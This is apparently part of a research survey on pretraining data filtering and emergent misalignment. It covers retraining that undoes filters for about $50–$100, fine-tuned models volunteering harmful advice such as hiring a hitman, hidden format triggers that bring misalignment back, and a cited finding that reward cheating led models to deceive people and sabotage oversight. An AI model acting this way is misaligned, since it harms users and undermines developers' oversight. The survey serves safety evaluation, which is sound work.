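Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest models trained on filtered data did about as well as guessing on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. One of these models wrote that bone cysts were a type of bacteria. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not affect scores in other subjects.

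They also express the loss as a compute slowdown, which is the ratio of the computing used to train the filtered model to the computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 7,000 when medical tokens were removed and about 30 with document filtering.

The ratio makes the difference in ability sound larger than it is. Each further improvement in prediction takes more computing than the last, so a moderate gap in ability can correspond to an enormous gap in computing. Restoring the missing knowledge would also take much less than 7,000 times as much computing, because someone could train the model directly on medical text, which is far more efficient than having it learn medicine from other text.

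The slowdown grew with model size, and a study of protein models found a similar trend. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) worked with the UK AI Security Institute to train versions of ESM-2, the protein model described earlier, without viral proteins. The worry is that someone might use such models to help design a dangerous virus. The versions ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and the widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent of the entries in the data.

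In one test, the models predicted how mutations change a protein. Maiwald and colleagues scored the predictions by their correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for ordinary models and by 0.071, about 36 percent as much, for models trained without viral proteins. Both kinds improved equally on other proteins.

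Filtered models therefore fall further behind unfiltered ones as they get larger, even though they don't get worse. The filtered protein models still improved at predicting mutations in viruses left out of their training data, presumably because viral proteins share features with other proteins. This kind of filter slows the growth of a capability but doesn't set a fixed limit on it.

The filter's effect also varied greatly between virus families, which the average over all viruses doesn't show. Among families with enough test sequences, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77.5 percent of the largest model's decline in predicting hidden amino acids. They were also the only family for which mutation predictions clearly got worse. The ordinary model was best at retroviruses, so the filter had the most ability to remove there.

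Narrower filters mostly affected the viral families they removed. Filtering is therefore precise, but a developer has to know in advance which families to remove. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. They expect longer training would have made the effects larger.

### Why a resistant filter can be cheap to undo

O'Brien and colleagues describe their filtered models as resistant to up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, or about 300 million tokens. A step is one round of adjustments to the model. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models usually failed within a few hundred steps, so the filtered models held out more than ten times as long. Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, but this training did not affect what the filtered models knew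 about the removed subject.

The likely reason is that unlearning hides knowledge a model already has, while filtering keeps the model from learning it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) provide some of the clearest evidence in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, then counted how many tokens of biology text each model needed to return to the level of a model trained normally.

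A model that had been made to unlearn biology needed 13 million tokens of further training to relearn it. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million tokens to learn the subject, and one trained with a stricter filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, needed 92 million.

Biology made up 3.7 percent of the 3.7 billion tokens in the original data, or about 137 million. The strictly filtered model therefore needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model had read, which is roughly what one would expect of a model learning the subject from scratch. The model that had gone through unlearning needed only a tenth as much, so it probably still had most of the knowledge.

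But a model needs little further training to learn one missing subject from scratch, because the developer has already trained it in grammar, arithmetic and general science. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, 300 million tokens were less than 0.1 percent of the tokens used to train the model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing that filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text and knew how to train a model.

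They measured the cost for their own protein models. Restoring the largest model's performance on viral proteins took $47 to $79 of computing, at $4 an hour per chip, and left it slightly worse at other proteins. Restoring the 650-million-parameter model cost about $15 at the same prices. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, though nobody has tested this.

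Filtering can be ten times as resistant to further training as the alternatives and still stop only people with very little money. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that anyone able to run 100 steps of training can almost certainly run several thousand more.

Maiwald and colleagues argue that good training text may be harder to get than computing power. The exam they used and its accompanying data had cost their makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. Scarcity of data is a much weaker defence for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public. Their estimate excludes the cost of finding those sequences, and they suggest also controlling access to the models or the data.

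The size of filtering's advantage also varies between studies. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning. It took 3 times as many when the model could read medical tokens without learning to predict them, and 13 times as many when a blank marker replaced those tokens. These studies used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so the factor of ten is probably not a general rule.

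Findings on the effect of scale also conflict. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues, who studied protein models, found that larger models needed more. The protein models were all trained on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data, which may explain part of the difference.

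Each of these figures measures the effort that one kind of retraining took. A better method might take less, so none of them is a bound in the sense used earlier. O'Brien and colleagues say that the worst case is at least as bad as their attacks show and could be worse. The effort of retraining matters less for a model that its developer keeps on its own servers, since outsiders can't train it freely. O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering is still useful for such models, because other safeguards sometimes fail.

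### What a filtered model can still find out

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that experts could answer unaided and non-experts could answer only with a relevant summary. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and use a scientific text.

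The same thing can happen without anyone pasting in a text, because many AI systems can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who could find the passage by searching could also read it without the model. That is less reassuring when the answer isn't contained in one paragraph, or when the reader would need help to understand it. Much of what people use general models for is help with understanding and combining texts.

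Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using text supplied in the prompt. The two methods seem to complement each other, since filtering keeps facts out of the model and circuit breaking disrupts how it handles the subject. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood both retraining and supplied text.

Models can sometimes also infer a fact that appears nowhere in their training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and a place called only "City 50337". No example named the place, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The model could identify the city as Paris without being given distances in the prompt or writing out its reasoning.

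In other tasks, models learned how biased a coin was from the results of individual tosses, or wrote out a mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than after training on the full set. It seems to have made the inference during training, which leaves no written reasoning to check. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this with evidence that fine-tuned models can describe behaviour that their training examples only demonstrated.

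A filter that deletes every statement of a dangerous fact could therefore leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it. It is unclear how likely this is in practice. The model in the Paris experiment had already learned a great deal about the city and only had to connect a new label to it, which would be easier than working out a missing laboratory procedure. It was also trained on about 5,000 examples concerning that one city, probably far more than the hints a careful filter would leave about any one fact.

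Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models learning complicated structures. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, and developers have since replaced both with stronger models. Rathi and Radford raise a related doubt about their own results, which is that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter. Filtering would then stop becoming more effective as models grow.

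Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found that they were not consistently harder to turn towards harmful behaviour. They suspect this is because knowing ordinary English is enough to produce abuse, whereas the details of a virus appear in only a small share of documents. A model may even need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it.

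A model without medical knowledge might not know when to refuse a medical question. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. Models that had never seen medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Models trained with document filtering refused other questions nearly as often as medical ones.

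Rathi and Radford think the task was easy for the token-filtered models because they only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The same models struggled to tell neurology from the study of infectious disease. A developer who wanted to permit one and refuse the other would probably find a filtered model hard to control.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filters depend on labels that are often wrong. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier that O'Brien's team built catches 98 percent of its target documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. When they changed more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A more aggressive filter can compensate by removing anything doubtful, but this somewhat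 weakens the model's other abilities.

Some researchers therefore train on everything but control where the model stores what it learns. Training normally adjusts all of a model's parameters after each batch of examples. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) restricts which parameters each example can change. If every text on virology changes only one small group of parameters, the developer can delete that group afterwards and keep the rest of the model.

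This can work even when many examples lack labels. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single position in its internal representation. They treated no other word specially, yet "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became strongly associated with that position. They call this absorption, meaning that once part of a network specialises in a subject, what the network learns from related material tends to be stored there too.

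In a test on children's stories, researchers tried to remove what a small model had learned from stories about trees and forests. When they labelled only some of those stories, their method worked better than filtering, which would have treated every unlabelled story as ordinary training data.

To measure how much unlabelled material leaks into the rest of a model, Shilov and colleagues trained one on stories in English and Spanish, left 144 million tokens of the Spanish unlabelled, and then deleted the Spanish parameters. Afterwards, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked. The leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

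In the Wikipedia experiment, restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens, the same as after strict filtering. The model also kept more of its knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strictly filtered one. An ordinary model could have reached the same general ability with 5 or 6 percent less computing than the method used.

A hospital or a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to want knowledge that the public version of a model should lack. With filtering, a developer has to train a separate model for each group of users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead adds a small module to the network for each restricted subject. Their subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. Text on virology always trains the virology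 module and sometimes also trains the shared part of the network. The developer can then switch each module on or off for different users.

Roland and colleagues compared a modular model with separately filtered models in five versions, one with no restricted subjects and four with one restricted subject each. The modular model closely matched the filtered models and took a fifth as much training. Four modules can in principle give 16 combinations from a single training run, and switching them all on together did not reduce performance. Add-on modules trained after the main model worked about as well one at a time, but interfered with one another when combined.

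The modular design had its clearest advantage when half the labels were missing. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of training an ordinary model would need to perform as well. On the subjects they wanted to remove, the filtered model scored 0.85, and the modular model with its modules switched off scored 0.60.

A model trained without the material is still far from ignorant of the subject. Much of what a small model learns from a virology paper is general English and scientific style, which it can learn equally well from other text. Roland and colleagues suggest that the gap between restricted and ordinary models widened between 50 million and 5 billion parameters because larger models had more specialised knowledge to lose.

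The researchers also tested recovery with only about half a million tokens, which they describe as a limited attack. They don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. They add that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a restricted subject from a permitted one when the two overlap heavily. Virology and vaccine research are an example.

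### What developers report about their own filtering

Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading AI companies use some basic form of training data filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues looked at what several of these companies had said publicly by 2025. None had given precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it judged the result.

Some makers of biological models have left viral data out of training. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a successor to ESM-2, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its makers found that this made it much worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins, with little change elsewhere.

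Large AI companies are interested in better methods. Rathi and several of the *Beyond Data Filtering* researchers work at Anthropic, which also supplied computing for Roland and colleagues' larger experiments. But these papers are about research models and don't show what Anthropic does with the models it sells.

An auditor would want to see the filter, its error rates and a comparison with an unfiltered model. The comparison is expensive because it requires training a second large model that the developer may never use. Developers also have a good reason to keep some details private, because an attacker could use a list of removed documents to decide what to train on. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the text they had removed.

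## Does fine-tuning on a narrow task change only that task?

Most firms that adapt a general model cannot control its pretraining data, but they can choose every example they fine-tune it on. They may naturally assume that these examples show how the model will change. For example, a firm that fine-tunes a model on tax questions might test its tax answers and expect its answers on other subjects to stay the same.

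Since 2025, researchers have shown that fine-tuning on harmful examples from one subject can make some models give harmful answers on many others. This is called emergent misalignment. An answer is misaligned if it goes against what developers and users want, for example by deceiving someone or recommending violence.

### The insecure code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They first released the finding in February 2025, and *Nature* published this fuller account the following January.

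Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant replied with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. In one example, the code copied a file as requested but also allowed everyone on the computer to change it.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When one user complained of boredom, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs, and when another said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman.

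To measure this, the researchers asked eight open questions many times. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, so that gibberish would not count as misaligned. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 percent.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers chose the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. On a wider set of 48 questions, fixed in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was 6 percent, which would still be alarming in a chatbot with millions of users.

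Insecure code alone does not seem to explain the result. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned other copies on the same code, but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. These copies did not become broadly misaligned on the same questions, nor did copies fine-tuned on secure code. The researchers suggest that the assistant's apparent intent makes the difference, because secretly giving a beginner unsafe code is bad behavior in a way that supplying it for a lesson is not.

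Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so, but they did not show the same broad misalignment as the insecure-code model. That model usually still refused harmful requests, yet it volunteered harmful advice to people who had not asked for it. A safety test made up only of harmful requests could therefore miss the problem.

Other data can have the same effect. In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, then removed that instruction from the examples. The lists often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Models fine-tuned on these lists gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

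Most of these data sets were written at least partly by other AI models, which might have left unusual patterns in them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, therefore used people's online answers to chemistry questions. Fine-tuning on the most heavily downvoted answers caused broad misalignment. The most upvoted answers caused less, but bad intent can't easily explain why they caused any.

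The effect does not depend on a model's earlier safety training either. Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had only been pretrained. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models with different pretraining data, including one given extra material meant to encourage good behaviour. All four became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

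Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, tried to make a model that was bad only at medicine and found it surprisingly difficult. After ordinary fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones.

Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did little to prevent broad misalignment, which still appeared when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When there was enough good advice to eliminate the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time, so it had not learned the narrow task either.

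They succeeded by penalising changes in other fields. During training, they compared the fine-tuned model with the original on non-medical examples, using a measure called KL divergence. For the probabilities of the next word, it can be written as:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the two models give to word x, and the sum covers all possible words. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly. Suppose only two words are possible and the original model gives them probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. If the fine-tuned model gives them 80 and 20 percent, the divergence is about 0.04. If it gives them 50 percent each, the divergence is about 0.37.

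Training then had to reduce both the error in reproducing the bad medical advice and the divergence in other fields, with a large weight on the divergence. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. A narrowly harmful model is therefore possible, but ordinary fine-tuning tends not to produce one.

To find the reason, Soligo and colleagues compared the efficiency of the broad and narrow changes to the model, meaning how well each change fits the training examples for its size. They scaled each change up and down and measured the training error at each size. The broad change usually needed to be smaller, and at its best size it still had a lower error than the narrow one.

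One test of stability added random noise to each change, and the narrow model's error rose faster. In another test, models that had learned only the narrow task were trained further on bad medical advice without the penalty, and they became broadly misaligned.

Surprisingly, a generally misaligned model is better at reproducing bad medical advice than a narrowly misaligned one. The researchers suggest this is because the narrow model has to recognise a question as medical before giving a bad answer, and training heavily penalises the cases it misses. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a broad model always gives the word in the training data a probability of 80 percent, for an average penalty of 0.22. A narrow model might give that word 95 percent in 19 cases out of 20, but only 1 percent in the case it fails to recognise.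 Its average penalty would be higher, at 0.28, although it does better in most cases.

This explanation is incomplete. Language models are generally good at recognising medical questions, and treating every doubtful question as medical would not explain why a model praises dictators. Zhang and colleagues did find more evidence that the narrow solution is hard to reach. They tried different schedules for the size of the adjustments during training, and none gave clearly better general behaviour for the same fit to the training data.

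Soligo and colleagues also found that a weak penalty can appear to prevent general misalignment when it hasn't. Some models trained this way gave no misaligned answers at first, but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made. The models had learned the broad behaviour, but too weakly for the test to detect it.

### A persona that existed before fine-tuning

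If the broad change is easy to learn, something inside the model may already connect bad medical advice with other bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) argues that this connection is a representation of the kind of person speaking. People's traits tend to show in their writing on any subject, so representing those traits helps a model predict human text. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice might then shift the model towards writing like a reckless person on every subject.

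Nadaf looked for this representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same text twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of them as careful. Since the text was identical, any difference in internal activity had to come from the description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf found the four main directions in which the model's 5,120-dimensional internal activity differed. These sets of directions, or subspaces, overlapped across subjects far more than chance would predict.

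Nadaf then blocked the persona subspace throughout harmful fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Blocking a random subspace with the same number of directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Nadaf also added the persona subspace to the original model's internal activity, without any fine-tuning. As the strength increased, the rate rose to 45.4 percent while the answers remained coherent. Adding a random direction had no such effect.

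These results are good evidence that the subspace can cause misalignment. But with the subspace blocked, the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it had been trained to give, so Nadaf can't tell whether the method removed misalignment or the ability to play any bad character. When the subspace was blocked only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third, so the subspace may not be the only cause.

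Nadaf's study used a single model, and its answers did not reproduce the result of one of the original controls. Versions fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent when the requests described the same code as educational. However, a more sensitive measurement of the first training step found a small difference in the expected direction.

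In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. They tested models on 822 prompts from real conversations. They measured each prompt's distance from the average fine-tuning example, using the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts received the most harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. Models simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

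That correlation probably overstates how well anyone could predict the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged harm over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer where the relationship was strongest for each model. The pattern appeared across many layers, though, and was almost absent before fine-tuning.

They also found that the internal direction linked to misalignment depended on the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice had similar directions, while a model fine-tuned on insecure code had a very different one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

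The two explanations may be compatible. A model could have a general representation of a reckless speaker and still express it most on prompts that resemble its fine-tuning data. But a single evil persona does not easily explain why different data produce different kinds of harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations. The paper describes the cause of the broad spread as still contested.

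### How broad is the spread?

Some people think "broad" is the wrong word. One critic argued that going from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice is a short step, because both are plain-English advice to someone who wants to know what to do. Going from insecure code to bad relationship advice is a longer step, and it happens much less often, at a rate of about 5 percent in an open Qwen model.

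The researchers who made the bad-advice data replied that they define breadth by subject. They consider recommending the wrong vitamin far removed from suggesting that a user murder her husband, even if both are advice. They also cited OpenAI research in which training on examples of cheating to earn rewards made a model more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight.

The disagreement is partly about words, but experiments on format support the critic's point. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. In the original experiment, the misalignment rate for the insecure-code version of GPT-4o also depended on format, rising from 20 to 65 percent when the test questions resembled coding tasks.

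The effect also depends heavily on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They counted only the difference between the two versions, since almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became consistently misaligned in both training runs.

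Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned even small chat models, some with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Insecure code may be a weak way to cause the effect in small models. Li and colleagues also found the effect in a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, which came out in 2026.

How far misalignment spreads may also depend on how well the model already knows the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) taught a model several artificial tasks, then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task at a time. Misalignment spread further from tasks the model had learned well than from those it had learned poorly. If this also holds for real tasks, the risk of misalignment spreading in a general model could be highest when a firm fine-tunes it on a task it already does well.

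### Remedies that leave the behaviour behind a trigger

Stopping training early may prevent broad misalignment, but the evidence is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, and that stopping at the last safe point kept an average of 93 percent of the coding performance. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, coding performance and misalignment developed too closely together for early stopping to be a reliable fix.

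Early stopping may also hide some of the problem. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek model did about as well as one trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three other remedies: mixing bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and explaining the bad behaviour in the training prompt. All three reduced misalignment on standard questions. But the models could still become broadly misaligned when a prompt contained something resembling the bad training data.

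One of their data sets consisted of recipes. In one version, 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on these recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. When a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3 percent were.

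Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Earlier work at OpenAI had suggested that at least 75 percent of the examples had to be insecure before a model became broadly misaligned. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o looked safe on the standard questions, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when it was told to put them in a coding template.

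Training on good examples afterwards worked better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. With the coding template, the model's rate fell to 0.41 percent, about one answer in 240. This was still about ten times its rate without the template, and a short test would probably miss it.

In the third remedy, inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during fine-tuning that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They leave the instruction out when people use the model, hoping the behaviour will disappear with it. Dubiński and colleagues found that other instructions could bring the behaviour back. In models inoculated against insecure code, even an instruction to be a truth-seeking AI caused misaligned answers, though it did not affect the original model.

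The triggers can be very hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with thousands of ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models said their name was Hitler 31 percent of the time when the question was formatted like those 90 examples. Training with an inoculation instruction, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, usually prevented this. But when the prompt included that instruction, the rate was nearly 100 percent. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour in many cases.

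These findings also weaken the evidence from the original educational control. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they worded the questions like the classroom requests used in training, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-4o. Describing the code as educational therefore seems to limit the spread of misalignment, but it does not always prevent it.

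Inoculation can still be worthwhile. Anthropic has reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in its own reinforcement learning, and that it has begun using the method to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation left less hidden misalignment in GPT-4.1 when they trained the model on its own answers instead of another model's. Under the exact inoculation instruction, the misalignment rate was 11.6 percent with its own answers and 21.6 percent with the other model's. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped.

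Their experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, so the figures may not apply to how companies train commercial models. But the researchers describe a similar result from Anthropic's more realistic work. After some models had learned to cheat on tasks, further safety training eliminated misalignment in tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70 percent of it remained in tests where the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks on their own.

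### Does good behaviour spread too?

If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow set of examples, good behaviour might too. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tested this on a model that had been trained only to be helpful. The researchers fine-tuned it on answers that followed a written set of ethical principles, but left out whole categories of safety questions. The model gave fewer harmful answers in those categories than before the fine-tuning.

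The result is encouraging, but a model trained only to be helpful has a lot of room to improve. The researchers also compared ethical approaches and found that the ranking could change between familiar and unfamiliar questions. A developer who chose the approach that worked best on questions like the training examples might therefore choose the wrong one for other situations.

Training on harmless examples can also undo some of the damage from harmful ones. Betley and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which a small amount of this training greatly reduced misalignment, even when the examples came from one unrelated field. This may not be a complete cure, because the model could still be misaligned when a hidden trigger like those described above is present.

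*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an early result in which a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately. The researchers later found that this was largely due to differences in answer length. After they evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They concluded that the whole effect was more fragile than earlier work had suggested.

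Narrow training on good examples can also make behaviour worse. Schreiber and Goldstein saw some deterioration even in models fine-tuned on secure code. Firms usually fine-tune on correct answers in their own field, such as medicine, and this therefore carries risks too, even if they are milder.

### What fine-tuning data can tell an evaluator

An evaluator can't treat fine-tuning data as a bound on how a model will behave. The 6,000 coding examples contained nothing about hitmen or expired medicine, and someone who read them all might have seen only careless programming. Removing most of the bad examples may not prevent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues still found it under the coding template when only 5 percent of the examples contained insecure code.

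The fine-tuning data are still useful for deciding what to test, because misalignment is most likely on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning examples, even when the subject is different. If a firm fine-tunes a model to write letters for a bank, an evaluator could ask it about health, relationships and politics, first in plain language and then with a request to answer in the form of a bank letter. Asking only about banking would miss the spread to other subjects, and asking only in plain language might miss misalignment triggered by the letter format.

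The evaluator needs to see the fine-tuning data to write such tests. Dubiński and colleagues think that someone without the data is unlikely to guess the right cues, and that testing every possible trigger may be impractical. Fine-tuning may also leave traces inside a model that an auditor could look for.

The evaluator also needs a baseline. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that testing only the fine-tuned model can confuse problems the model already had with problems that fine-tuning caused. Testing the original model as well helps separate them. Adding a second copy fine-tuned on clean examples of the same task, as Schreiber and Goldstein did, is better still. Fine-tuning that copy costs much less than the second pretraining run needed to check a data filter.

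Even a careful comparison covers only the prompts that someone tried. A firmer limit has to come from the system's design, such as the hospital triage model's fixed list of categories. A model that writes free text has no such limit, even if its fine-tuning data are narrow.

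## Does a general model stay safe when it is specialised for a field such as medicine?

Most firms that specialise a model fine-tune it on harmless data, such as exam questions, doctors' answers, contracts or financial reports. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can make a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests. This differs from emergent misalignment because the model may only answer requests it would previously have refused, without volunteering bad advice.

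*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) suggests that medical fine-tuning may weaken a model's earlier training to refuse, because it rewards the model for doing what the question asks. Almost every question in a medical exam should be answered, so a model trained on thousands of them gets little practice in refusing.

As with harmful fine-tuning, a fair test compares the specialised model with the model it was made from.

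### Medical models compared with their starting models

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in Japanese on requests that violate the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. Each test is a conversation with three messages from the user. The first is typically innocent, such as an academic question, and the next two move towards something a doctor should refuse. Two other language models score each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers average the two scores. A score of 1 or 2 means the model completely failed to refuse.

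The test included two medical models called II-Medical, which their developers had fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and its medical version scored 4.50. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 6.40 and its medical version scored 4.85. Both medical models scored below 4 by the third message.

The median score for all models fell from about 9.5 on the first message to 5.5 on the third. Some of that fall must reflect worse requests, since any model can answer an innocent question safely. The two scoring models agreed only moderately on individual replies, with a correlation of 0.64, but their average scores for whole models had a correlation of 0.975, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the score for any one reply. The scores may overstate how safe the models are, because Liu and colleagues fixed the user's messages in advance, whereas a determined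 person would respond to each refusal.

A medical model can also be unsafe when nobody asks for anything harmful. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (June 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical exam questions and conversations between doctors and patients. They gave both models tidy clinical cases, then messier versions of the same cases.

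In one test, the messier version included a patient who contradicted the evidence, for example by denying that he drank when his blood tests suggested liver damage from alcohol. The general model judged 33 of 40 tidy cases correctly, but reversed 9 of those judgements when the patient contradicted the evidence. The medical model judged 28 correctly and reversed 14 of those. When patients described urgent symptoms in everyday language, the general model reversed 8 of 38 correct judgements and the medical model reversed 10 of 34.

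Another test changed details such as the patient's sex, age or home area, which should have made no difference. The general model picked out noticeably different clinical facts in 6 of 40 cases, and the medical model did so in 13.

These samples are small. If fine-tuning had no effect and the two models' results were independent, gaps as large as those in the contradiction and patient-detail tests would each occur by chance about one time in nine. Shen and colleagues tested the medical model's results for statistical significance against other models and against its own earlier answers, but not against Qwen3-8B. They also write that the medical model did worse on every safety measure, but its score for extracting facts from emotional accounts, a task on which both models did very poorly, rose slightly.

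### The same starting model with very different results

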